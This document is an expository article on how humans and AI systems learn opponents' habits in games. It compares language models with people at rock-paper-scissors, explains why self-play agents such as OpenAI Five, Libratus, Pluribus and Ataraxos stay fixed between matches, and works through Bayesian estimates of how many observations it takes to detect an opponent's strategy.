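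A second comparison found a similar split between models in a much shorter game. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had people and models play 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents. The simplest did not reason about the other player's thinking, the next predicted the player's throws, and the third allowed for the player predicting its throws. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three and did best against the most sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated. An older-style model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one that does not reason at length before answering, earned less than people overall.

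Forty rounds test learning speed more strictly than 300, so this result supports the claim that the best models learn quickly. But in the other game Sohail and colleagues tested, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect, GPT-5 and people earned about the same.

### How recent the advantage is

Not long ago, language models did worse than people. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier OpenAI models in ten-round games against bots. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play because they could not infer anything about the opponent from the list of past throws. GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modeling but was still worse than people.

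Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to progress in the models. But the tests also differ in other ways, including length. Ten rounds leave little time to notice an opponent's habit and even less to exploit it, so a model that needs 30 rounds would do badly in the ten-round test and could do well in the longer one.

Results on an intermediate model make progress the more likely explanation. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o against the same seven fixed bots that the students had faced. When it chose its throws directly, it performed at or below chance against all but one of them. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it won between 14% and 50% of its rounds against the simple bots, while people won around 60%. The 14% rate is well below chance, so at least one bot regularly made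 a throw that GPT-4o had not anticipated. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models later did better than people on this test, so the length of the game cannot explain the improvement.

Cross and colleagues also located the step at which GPT-4o failed. They built a system around it that wrote down guesses about the opponent's strategy in plain words and used the best five to predict the next throw. Each guess's score rose or fell depending on whether its prediction came true. Once a guess had scored well enough, the system acted on that guess until it stopped working. With this system, GPT-4o won 74% to 77% of its rounds against most of the simple bots, but it still struggled against the harder ones, much as people do.

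When the researchers told the system each bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of its rounds against six of the seven bots. GPT-4o could therefore work out the right throw once it knew the rule, but it had trouble guessing the rule. Generating more guesses of the same kind did not help. The smaller Qwen model that Cai and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and could not make good use of a correct description.

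GPT-4o did worse than chance against the bot that copied its last throw, although people find that bot easy to beat. The system kept predicting that the bot would throw whatever would *beat* the last throw. When Cross and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3, the same system did well against the copying bot but poorly against bots that GPT-4o could beat. They ran only three games per condition, so small differences between the models mean little, but a score averaged over several opponents can still hide a large gap in the patterns a model detects.

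### What the fitted programs suggest

To find out why the stronger models did better than people, Wang and colleagues looked for short programs that would predict each player's throws. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system for improving code. A language model proposed changes, starting from a program that throws at random. The system fitted each new version to recorded games and scored it on how well it predicted throws and how simple it was. For each type of player, the researchers then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

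All five programs, one for people and one for each model, had two parts. The first learns which throws have been paying off. The second keeps a record of the opponent's throws, uses it to predict the next one, and favors the counter. The size of that record differed:

- The program for people keeps three numbers, for how often the opponent has thrown rock, paper and scissors. The one for GPT OSS 120B does the same.
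- The programs for the two Gemini models keep nine, for how often each throw has followed each other throw.
- The program for GPT-5.1 keeps 27, for how often each throw has followed each pair of throws.

The difference matters against a bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors. A player who only counts throws sees each one a third of the time and will never find the habit, however long the match lasts. A player who keeps nine numbers, counting which throw follows which, soon sees that paper follows rock. Statistics limits how quickly any learner can be sure of such a habit.

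People easily beat the cycling bots, which they could not have done by tracking single-throw frequencies alone. The other part of the human program explains how they did it. It learns how well each throw has scored, given the player's own last throw and the opponent's recent ones. It can learn that scissors scores well after the opponent has thrown rock without predicting that paper comes next. The claim that people track only single-throw frequencies is therefore true of only one part of the program.

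Learning speed could also depend on which estimates a program updates after each round. The human program updates only its estimate for the throw the player made. The programs for the models also update their estimates for the other throws, based on what those throws would have earned. A player can easily work this out once the opponent's throw is known, and so learn about several throws from one round. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the program for GPT OSS 120B updates the other throws too.

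### Why a good fit is still a hypothesis

AlphaEvolve selects programs because they predict behavior, but different mechanisms can produce the same throws. Wang and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses about the mechanism, and their own results give good reasons for this caution.

They scored each program by, roughly, the probability it typically gave to the throw that the player actually made. Random guessing scores 0.333. An article about the study, *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro:

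| Program originally found for | Score when fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's games |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.506 |
| People | 0.476 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 |

The GPT-5.1 program, which uses 27 numbers, predicts Gemini's play almost exactly as well as Gemini's own program, which uses nine. The scores therefore give little reason to believe that Gemini tracks one earlier throw rather than two. The human program does worse by a statistically reliable margin, but it still predicts much of Gemini's play.

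The human program also had to describe all the students together, because most of them had played only one game. Their performance varied greatly. If a minority tracked sequences of throws and the rest did not, the best simple program for the whole group might leave sequences out. This was less of a problem for the model programs, since all of a model's games came from the same system with the same settings.

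Sohail and colleagues reached a different description by fitting a set of models that psychologists had written by hand. The model that best fitted GPT-5 assumes that a player may consider several layers of strategic thinking. In the model that best fitted people, players keep revising their estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. In the programs from Wang and colleagues' study, every player predicts the opponent without considering that the opponent may be doing the same. The two studies used different opponents and compared different sets of explanations. The models from both studies can predict behavior well even if neither study has found how the players actually decide.

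A better test would be to use a program to design a new bot. If people lack a record of which throw follows which, it should be possible to build a bot that Gemini beats but people fail to exploit, and to predict that result before anyone plays.

### Two seconds per round

The students took 691 seconds on average to play 300 rounds, or 2.3 seconds per round, including time spent looking at the result. They played for course credit, and the screen showed the current scores but not a list of past throws. The models had that list and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy, and their default settings allowed them to reason before answering.

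The language models may therefore have reasoned far more about each throw than a student clicking through the game. People in Sohail and colleagues' experiment had even less time, at most three seconds per throw. A useful test would give people the same list and a reason to take their time.

Both studies also compare models with ordinary players. Wang and colleagues expect experts to reason about an opponent in more sophisticated ways than the average student, and anyone who has practised against these bots would presumably know what kinds of rules to look for. Rock-paper-scissors is also a very small game. Players always see the opponent's choice after the round, and the counter is trivial to work out. In poker or Go, a player can correctly identify a habit and still not know how to exploit it.

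Neither people nor models played a series of linked matches. When a model began another game against the same bot, its list of past rounds started empty. A student who had discovered that the bot copied every throw would probably have remembered this the next day, but GPT-5.1 would have had to discover it again unless someone included the old rounds in the new prompt.

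## Why a policy trained by self-play stays the same between matches

A language model can use earlier matches if someone puts the record in its prompt, but most agents trained by self-play have no input for such a record. This results from several ordinary design choices, most of which make sense on their own.

### What self-play rewards

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that lost ten games in a row to one team, is a well-documented example. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the current policy controlled both teams in 80% of training games and played an older version of itself in the other 20%. The policy received rewards for winning and for smaller achievements such as collecting resources. After each batch of play, the training algorithm slightly raised the probability of actions that had turned out better than expected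 and slightly lowered the probability of those that had turned out worse.

Self-play rewards a policy for doing well on average against the opponents it plays, all of which are closely related. A policy that beats them all without telling them apart gets the full reward, so training does little to teach it to identify which one it is facing.

Training also scores each game separately. If an agent gave up a small advantage in one game to see how its opponent would respond, and used what it learned to win the next three, training would penalize the sacrifice and give it no credit for the later wins. People readily make this trade. Some of the table tennis players, for example, used their first game to test what the robot could do.

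Recent agents still train in much the same way. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game with winning or losing as its only reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The 256-game series was long enough for the agent to learn about its opponent, but its training had not rewarded it for doing so.

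### What is left when a match ends

Information about an opponent could reach the next match through the agent's weights, its memory, or what it observes when the match begins, but the usual setup blocks all three.

Designers normally freeze an agent's weights before it plays important matches, because any change could make the agent worse. D'Ambrosio and colleagues built their table tennis robot from many small networks with this risk in mind. They point out that with a single large network, they would have had to retest every ability whenever the weights changed.

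Updating a policy's weights between matches doesn't help it learn about an opponent if the training data don't include games against that opponent. OpenAI's training run continued throughout the public Arena event and ended the day after it closed. But the run used no human games, so even the latest version contained no information about the team that had found a way to win.

OpenAI Five had a memory within each game. Its network was recurrent, meaning it carried a set of numbers from one step to the next and updated them as it played. Those numbers could come to reflect the opposing team's style, but they went back to their starting values when a new game began.

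Keeping the memory from one game to the next would probably not have helped. The network had never trained with memory from an earlier game, so it would have had no practice using it, and most of it would have been about a battle that was already over. Even within a game, the algorithm traced the effects of stored information back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play. Longer memories could still form, but training encouraged them less directly.

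OpenAI Five also had no way to recognise its opponents. At each step it observed about 16,000 values, such as the health and position of each character, but none of them identified the people on the other team. Even with a complete record of every past opponent, it would still have needed a way to tell which records applied to the current match.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Poker is a good test of these design choices because a player who knows an opponent's habits can exploit them for thousands of hands. In January 2017, the program Libratus beat each of four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built it, report that it won an average of 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands and 20 days. One mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes, so Libratus won about 17,600 big blinds in total.

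Before the match, Libratus had played a simplified version of poker against itself to compute an approximate equilibrium strategy, called the blueprint. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to work through, so the blueprint covered only certain bet sizes. In the later betting rounds Libratus computed a new response to the opponent's exact bet, but in the first two it usually rounded the bet to the nearest size in the blueprint, so it might treat a $101 bet as $100. A professional could look for bet sizes at which the rounding caused expensive mistakes.

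Libratus used each day's play to find these gaps:

1. It counted which first-round bet sizes the four professionals, taken together, had used most.
2. It selected several that were common and far from any size in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, it computed an approximate equilibrium response to each.
4. In the morning, it added the responses that were good enough to the blueprint.

Libratus did learn between sessions, using its opponents' behavior to find where its own strategy needed work. If one of the professionals had folded too often against large bets, Libratus would not have started bluffing that person more. Brown and Sandholm point out that the repairs to its strategy work against everyone, including people Libratus has never played. They avoided targeting individuals because that would have made Libratus exploitable in turn.

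Brown and Sandholm made one small exception. For some bet sizes, the program computed a response that assumed the opponent always bet that amount, and used it only if the opponent did so most of the time. They describe this version as riskier and even exploitative.

Libratus also made its play harder for people to learn. It randomly raised or lowered its bet sizes in the later rounds by up to 8% from one hand to the next, so that its opponents had to keep adjusting.

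### Pluribus did not know who was at the table

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm (2019) presented Pluribus, which played six-player poker. It computed its blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server, for about $144 in rented computing. During a hand it searched for a better strategy than the blueprint, but it never adjusted to its opponents' tendencies.

| Contest | Hands | Average win per hand |
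|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, in two-player games | 120,000 | 147 mbb |
| One copy of Pluribus at a table with five professionals | 10,000 | 48 mbb |
| Five copies of Pluribus at a table with one professional | 10,000 | 32 mbb |

The two programs' margins are not directly comparable because two-player and six-player poker are different games. In the last contest, two professionals played 5,000 hands each.

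The second contest ran for 12 days, with five people from a pool of 13 playing each day. Each participant kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could track how each of the others played. Pluribus did not use the aliases and had no information about who its opponents were.

Part of Pluribus's search resembled opponent modeling. It allowed for each player continuing with the blueprint strategy or with one of three variants that folded, called or raised more often. This kept Pluribus from choosing a one-sided strategy that an opponent could easily punish. But it did not estimate which of the four strategies a particular person preferred, so it treated someone who had folded almost every hand for a week the same as a new player.

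Brown and Sandholm also had a practical reason for leaving exploitation out. In 2019, they judged that existing methods for exploiting poker opponents needed too many hands to compete with people, except in small games.

### Hidden pieces and habits in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks. A player normally learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights one of the player's own pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Over three weeks, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one.

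*Nature* published the work in 2026. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes a news report on a part of Ataraxos that predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. This is a different kind of inference from learning about an opponent, though the two sound similar.

Ataraxos has a neural network called the belief network, which Sokota and colleagues trained on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, where the true identity of every piece was recorded. In a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. Ataraxos then tries possible moves in each arrangement, plays on for up to 40 turns using its own policy for both sides, and favors the moves that lead to the best positions on average.

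The probability of a hidden arrangement, given the moves so far, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(arrangement | moves) ∝ P(arrangement) × P(moves | arrangement)

The first factor on the right depends on how a player likes to set up the pieces, and the second on how they move them. Ataraxos in effect takes both from self-play, so it interprets every opponent's moves as if it had made them itself.

Suppose an opponent's hidden piece is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it then advances straight towards one of yours. Suppose also that in self-play, strong pieces advance like this 60% of the time and weak ones, as a bluff, 20% of the time. The piece is then strong with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. But if this opponent advances weak pieces as often as strong ones, 60% of the time, the correct probability is 50%. A program that takes its probabilities from self-play will still estimate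 75% in the twentieth game, even if the first 19 revealed many bluffs.

Sokota and colleagues knew that people would play differently from Ataraxos, so while training the belief network they randomly switched off parts of it, a standard technique that helps a network handle unfamiliar cases. This should have improved its guesses about people in general, but it gave the network no information about Niemeijer in particular.

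What Ataraxos infers about a piece is also useless in the next game, which starts with a new arrangement. An opponent's habits are worth learning because they last from one game to the next.

### Why more training does not fill the gap

The policy could keep training on its matches against a particular person, but one person provides very little data.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI Five spent 10.7 years of game time playing people in the Arena, about as much as its self-play generated every 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure seems to count the time of all five heroes separately. OpenAI (2019) gives an average of 250 years of self-play a day, at which 10.7 years would take about an hour. Either way, four days of play against tens of thousands of people is very little compared with the 45,000 years of self-play that went into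 the system.

A single opponent provides far less data than self-play training uses. One game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps. At full scale, each update to OpenAI Five's weights used 2,949,120 steps, the equivalent of 147 games. The ten games that the successful team won in a row would have supplied 7% of the data for one update, and the whole training run made about seven million updates.

The designers could have updated the weights after every game instead, but those updates would be mostly noise. The algorithm estimates how good an action was from what happened afterwards, and in a single game a lucky fight can make a poor decision look good. Averaging over many games cancels out much of the luck. This noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so an update from one game would be roughly 12 times as noisy as one from 147 games.

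A person who loses a game can go over it repeatedly. Berner and colleagues tried the equivalent by training their system on each piece of data more than once. Using the data two or three times could halve the speed of training, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently. These tests covered only early training on a smaller scale, but the researchers concluded from them that their algorithms were sample inefficient, meaning that they needed a great deal of experience to learn.

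The algorithm also has to work out which of the 20,000 steps led to the defeat, a problem known as credit assignment. In OpenAI Five's training, a reward *n* steps in the future counted for γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. Berner and colleagues express this as a time horizon:

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ)

Here *T* is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. With a horizon of 3 minutes, a defeat 20 minutes away has about 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the longest tested, it has about 19%. Longer horizons improved play, so the algorithm could connect actions with results several minutes later. But an agent that loses to split-pushing has made thousands of small decisions that contributed to the loss, and most of them would have been fine against another team. A human captain can tell the team to stop chasing and leave two players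 at the base. The algorithm has to find the same change by adjusting the probabilities of individual actions.

### Six hours for one person

Researchers have trained a robot to suit particular people, but it took a lot of playing time. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) wanted a table tennis robot to keep a friendly rally going for as long as possible with one partner. They described each person's shots with 16 numbers giving the ranges of positions, speeds and landing points. The robot trained in simulation on shots within those ranges and then practised with the person. They updated the numbers from the new shots and repeated the process.

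D'Ambrosio and colleagues report that the real-world part took six hours for one person, so they did all the training for their later, competitive robot in simulation. Simulation is also a slow way to learn about someone. Each specialised skill in the later robot took at least 300 million additional simulated steps. At the robot's 50 decisions per second, that many steps would take 69 days of continuous play, whereas a match lasted three games.

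When Abeyruwan and colleagues started from a description of a person's shots that they had already refined with that person, beginners and intermediate players needed 35% of the practice to reach results similar to those of the full process. Much of the benefit of the full process therefore came from learning about the person's shots rather than from hours of tuning the policy. But refining the description had required earlier rounds of play.

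Training for one partner also made the robot worse with others. When different people played with these policies, performance fell to about 70% of its original level. Policies that had trained once in simulation and then practised with a single person kept about 30% of their original performance. The study had five players, four of whom were among its authors, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

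Game-playing agents forget in a similar way. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself because an agent that faces only its latest version can forget how to beat other opponents. Training on one person's games would narrow the agent's experience further. Adding enough self-play to prevent forgetting would again reduce that person's games to a tiny share of the data. Designers could keep a separate copy of the policy for each opponent, but each copy would need its own hours of play.

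### Does an unbeatable agent need to exploit anyone?

The designers of these systems reasonably argue that an agent nobody can beat does not need to learn anyone's weaknesses. As Brown and Sandholm argue in their paper on Pluribus, an equilibrium strategy already provides this security in a two-player zero-sum game if the rules favor neither side or the players alternate sides. Poker is so complicated that even experts make mistakes that cost them money against such a strategy. The agent can therefore win without looking for those mistakes, and trying to exploit them would only add risk.

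Ataraxos's results strongly support this view in practice. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had time between games to prepare, and earned $100 for every win. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this one-sided arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos still took 85% of the available points, counting a draw as half a win.

The evidence from Pluribus is weaker. In Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, Brown said that Pluribus defeats professionals even when they have time to observe its strategy and adapt. But its average win of 48 mbb per hand against five professionals had a standard error of 25. The difference between its results in the first and second halves of that contest would have a standard error of about 50, so the professionals could have improved by 100 mbb per hand, twice Pluribus's average margin,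 before the change could be clearly distinguished from luck.

The theoretical guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, which cannot be computed in practice for large games. For a game small enough to store in a lookup table, *StratFormer* reports a computed strategy with an exploitability below one millionth. Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability only in scaled-down versions of poker, so nobody knows exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from Libratus. They also note that people learned to beat the leading Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents after gaining experience against them, possibly because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. KataGo's weakness to the ring attack is another example.

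A fixed policy with a flaw can lose to the same plan indefinitely, so it needs some way to learn between matches. But it could repair its own strategy, as Libratus did, without exploiting any opponent. The best argument for exploitation is speed, since a counter to the one plan that keeps winning may be easier to find than a repair that works against every opponent.

With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium doesn't provide this guarantee. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each compute an equilibrium separately and take a place in it, they will almost never be evenly spaced. In a repeated game, a player who noticed where the other two usually stood could take the middle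 of the larger gap. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for Pluribus to beat strong human players consistently rather than to satisfy a theoretical definition. The case for its fixed strategy rests on its results and on the lack of a faster way to learn about opponents.

Exploiting an opponent matters most when the size of a win counts. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that equilibrium play against a fixed opponent can give up everything the best response would gain. This happens against the opponent who favors rock. In Lanctot and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tournament, a random player would break even but still finish far behind Greenberg.

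How much a player gives up by not exploiting its opponents depends on how they play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to take advantage of weak play. In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, the agent made its largest gains against reckless opponents who bet and bluffed too much. It gained almost nothing extra against cautious ones, because even the best response earns little against them. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, so learning to exploit others had not weakened its basic play much.

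Libratus and Pluribus played elite professionals, who presumably have few habits that lose them much money, and their makers mainly wanted to show that the programs could win. Both programs would probably win more against reckless amateurs, but they would also fall much further short of what they could win by exploiting their opponents' habits.

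## How many observations it takes to detect a habit

One opponent's games are far too few to retrain a large neural network, but detecting a single habit can take much less evidence. The amount needed depends on how strong the habit is and whether the learner already suspected it.

### Evidence per round

Ataraxos in effect uses Bayes' rule to guess an opponent's hidden pieces. The same rule works for hidden strategies:

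P(strategy | moves) ∝ P(strategy) × P(moves | strategy)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability the learner gave the strategy before the match. The second is the probability that an opponent using this strategy would make the observed moves.

Suppose an opponent either throws at random or is the rock-lover, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The rock-lover throws rock 1.5 times as often as a random player, so each rock multiplies the odds that the opponent is the rock-lover by 1.5, and each paper or scissors multiplies them by 0.75. If the odds start even and five of ten throws are rock, the odds rise to only 1.8 to 1.

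Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to see how fast the evidence builds up. The average gain per round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the habit and random play:

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of throw *x* under the habit, *q*(*x*) is its probability under random play, which is always 1/3, and the sum covers the three throws. For the rock-lover, *D* is 0.5 ln 1.5 + 0.5 ln 0.75, or 0.059 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so the learner needs about 51 rounds.

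An opponent who makes one known throw 90% of the time, and each of the others 5% of the time, provides 0.70 nats of evidence per round, so about 4 rounds are enough to detect the habit. The known throw can change from round to round, as with a bot that copies the player's last throw, provided that the learner is already testing for that rule.

Starting from even odds is optimistic. A learner that initially gives the habit only a 1-in-100 chance needs enough evidence to offset odds of 99 to 1 against the habit and then reach 20 to 1 in favor.

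| Habit | Nats per round | Rounds from even odds | Rounds from 1 in 100 | Rounds from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock half the time | 0.059 | 51 | 129 | 285 |
| A known throw 90% of the time | 0.70 | 4 | 11 | 24 |

These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot with the weaker habit. After 51 rounds against the opponent who favors rock, half of ideal learners would have reached odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the habit, but 13% would still think random play more likely.

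People do much worse than this with weak habits. In *Sequential Decisions*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Stöttinger and colleagues (2014) analyzed an experiment in which healthy people and patients with brain damage played 600 rounds against a computer. The computer threw at random for 200 rounds, threw rock half the time for the next 200, and threw paper 80% of the time for the last 200. By the end of the rock phase, an ideal learner would have had evidence of more than 100,000 to 1 for the habit, but no group showed any sign of having learned it. The players did not know that the computer would change its strategy, and 200 random rounds may have persuaded them that it had no habits.

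Healthy players learned the computer's habit of throwing paper, which an ideal learner would detect in about 7 rounds. In rounds 11 to 40, they fell behind a program that predicted the computer's next throw from its recent ones, but they then caught up. Their play was closer to that of a second program, which learned which of its own throws had been winning and didn't predict the computer's throws.

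### What a good guess is worth

Lowering a habit's prior from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million adds only 13 rounds to the time needed to detect it, if the opponent follows the habit 90% of the time. A learner can therefore keep a very long list of possible habits without needing much more evidence, although checking them all takes computation. But it can't detect a habit that is missing from the list, because that habit has a prior of zero and no amount of evidence can raise it.

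A learner who has to build a rule from counts needs many more rounds than one who already has the rule in mind. Suppose an opponent's next throw depends on which of nine things happened in the last round, and the opponent follows this rule 90% of the time. A learner who starts by giving the whole rule a 1-in-100 chance can test it in every round and needs about 11 rounds to detect it. A learner who treats the nine situations separately, and gives the right habit in each a 1-in-100 chance, needs about 11 rounds in each situation, or about 100 in total if the situations are equally common. With 27 situations, the total is about 300.

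Both learners see the same throws from the same opponent. If a match lasts ten rounds, the first learner will typically find the habit early in the second match, while the other will need about ten matches. Therefore, only a learner that starts with good guesses about which weaknesses are likely can find an opponent's weakness within a few matches.

Enough data doesn't guarantee success either. The students played 300 rounds against the bot with a nine-situation rule, about three times as many as the slower learner needs, yet they never beat chance. Wang and colleagues found that all four language models also scored close to chance against that bot. The models probably either never considered the right rule or failed to distinguish the nine situations.

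### Where good guesses come from

People bring a great deal of knowledge to an unfamiliar game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much some of it helps. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. They then changed the graphics to hide various clues without changing the game itself. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions.

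| What the graphics hid | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object was | 4.3 minutes |
| What the objects were and where they were | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues studied | 20 minutes |

In another version, the dangerous objects looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. People took 6.1 minutes, longer than when the objects were plain blocks, so a misleading prior about the objects slowed them more than having none.

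The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions of the game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built to treat similar images similarly.

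These clues explain only part of the human advantage. In a simple game that both people and the agent could finish, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the altered ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even without the clues, people needed about 600 times fewer actions. They also knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, and they may learn more from each attempt.

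None of this directly concerns opponents. Knowing that keys open doors doesn't help anyone guess whether a table tennis player is weak against underspin. Dubey and colleagues left people's understanding of other minds to future research. Their results therefore support the general claim that priors speed up learning, but don't show that people have good priors about an opponent's habits.

In *The Effects of Prior Learned Strategies on Updating an Opponent's Strategy* (2014), people played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that followed one biased strategy and then switched to another. They generally adapted more efficiently when the new strategy resembled the old one. Experience with earlier opponents therefore seems to shape what people look for, which helps if the next opponent is similar.

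A machine could also start with useful guesses about people. Wang and colleagues cite studies that found people tend to favor rock on their first throw, often repeat a winning throw, and often change a losing one. An agent that begins with these guesses would need less evidence from each new person. Ganzfried and Sun suggest computing a prior from a database of earlier play.

### Habits that appear once per match

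In rock-paper-scissors, every round can reveal the opponent's habit. In a longer game, a player may choose an opening or an overall plan only once per match, so gathering 4 or 51 observations takes 4 or 51 matches, and hardly anyone plays the same person 51 times.

A distinctive plan is easier to detect because few other players use it. Suppose one Dota 2 team split-pushes in 90% of its matches, while most teams do so in 10%. Each match in which the team split-pushes multiplies the odds that it has the habit by 9. If the initial chance is 1 in 100, four such matches in a row raise the odds to 66 to 1. On these assumptions, OpenAI Five could have had enough evidence well before the end of its ten straight losses, if it had stored the earlier matches and had data on how most human teams play.

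Learning from results is usually slower than learning from an opponent's moves, because luck affects results so much. A poker player who waits to see which strategy makes money may need thousands of hands; Pluribus's average win was still uncertain after 10,000. The opponent's bets, however, provide some evidence in almost every hand.

### Cards that stay hidden

Poker bets are harder to interpret than throws in rock-paper-scissors because their meaning depends on the player's cards. If either player folds, the opponent's cards usually stay hidden, so a bluff looks the same as a bet with a strong hand.

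Suppose an opponent has a strong hand half the time and a weak one half the time, and bets with 90% of the strong ones. An honest player bets with 10% of weak hands and a bluffer with 50%. If the opponent always showed the cards afterwards, an observer who started at even odds would need about 12 hands to identify a bluffer at odds of 20 to 1. If the cards always stayed hidden, the observer would need about 36 hands, because the only clue would be how often the opponent bet, which is 70% of the time for the bluffer and 50% for the honest player.

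Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked out how to use both kinds of hands. When the players show their cards, the probability of the hand under a candidate strategy is proportional to the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions with those cards. When someone folds, the program adds up that product for every set of cards the opponent could have held:

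P(folded hand | β) ∝ Σ_D Π_i β(bᵢ | D)

Here β is the candidate strategy, D is a possible set of private cards, and bᵢ is the opponent's *i*th action. The probabilities in β also depend on the shared cards and the earlier bets. The relative probability of each strategy is the product of these results over all the hands played, multiplied by the prior.

Southey and colleagues note that a match against a person may last no more than two or three hundred hands, so they tested the method in matches of 200. They used two games:

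- Leduc hold'em has a six-card deck and is small enough for a program to keep separate probabilities for every decision. The prior was very broad and treated each decision independently.
- Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ states, so a program will practically never see exactly the same situation twice. An expert therefore designed a prior that generates a complete strategy from ten numbers, such as how often the player bluffs and how strong a hand must be to raise.

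Before each match, the program drew 1,000 candidate strategies from the prior. In Leduc hold'em, one candidate became much more probable than all the others in fewer than 20 hands. The program earned more than Vexbot, an existing opponent-modeling program, when the opponents also came from the prior.

The 20-hand figure overstates how well the program learned, because the most probable of 1,000 candidates can still be a poor description of the opponent. One candidate also quickly became much more probable than the rest when the opponent was playing an equilibrium strategy, which the prior described badly. Southey and colleagues expected this to happen more slowly with more candidates, so the program probably became confident too soon.

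In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian program did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the match. The opponents again came from the Bayesian program's own prior, which is the best case for a Bayesian learner, and 200 hands may still have been too few. The method also assumes a fixed strategy, but opponents in real matches can change theirs.

### Using an equilibrium strategy as the first guess

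Southey and colleagues suggested equilibrium strategies and records of human play as sources of better priors. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) tried equilibrium strategies in the same form of Texas hold'em. Their program first assumes that the opponent plays an approximate equilibrium strategy, then looks for departures from it.

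For each sequence of bets and shared cards, the program estimates the probability of an action as

(5*p* + *c*) / (5 + *n*)

where *p* is the equilibrium probability of the action, *n* is how many times the opponent has faced the situation, and *c* is how many of those times the opponent chose the action. The prior therefore counts as much as five real observations. Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises half the time. If the opponent has raised in 3 of 10 cases, the estimate is 37%. After 30 raises in 100 cases it is 31%, and the prior hardly matters any more.

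This gives the frequency of raises but not which hands the opponent raises with, so the program makes a cautious guess. If the opponent raises 30% of the time when the equilibrium rate is 50%, the program starts from the equilibrium strategy and removes the weakest raising hands until 30% are left. It never uses the cards that players show at the end of a hand, which avoids the problem of folded hands but ignores some of the best evidence.

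In matches of 3,000 hands, the program played an approximate equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 while it collected data. It then started exploiting the opponent, and updated its model every 50 hands. These were its average winnings per hand, in units of the game's smaller bet size:

| Opponent | Equilibrium play throughout | With opponent modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 0.65 | 0.72 |
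| Always raises | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| GUS2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Tommybot | 0.55 | 1.05 |

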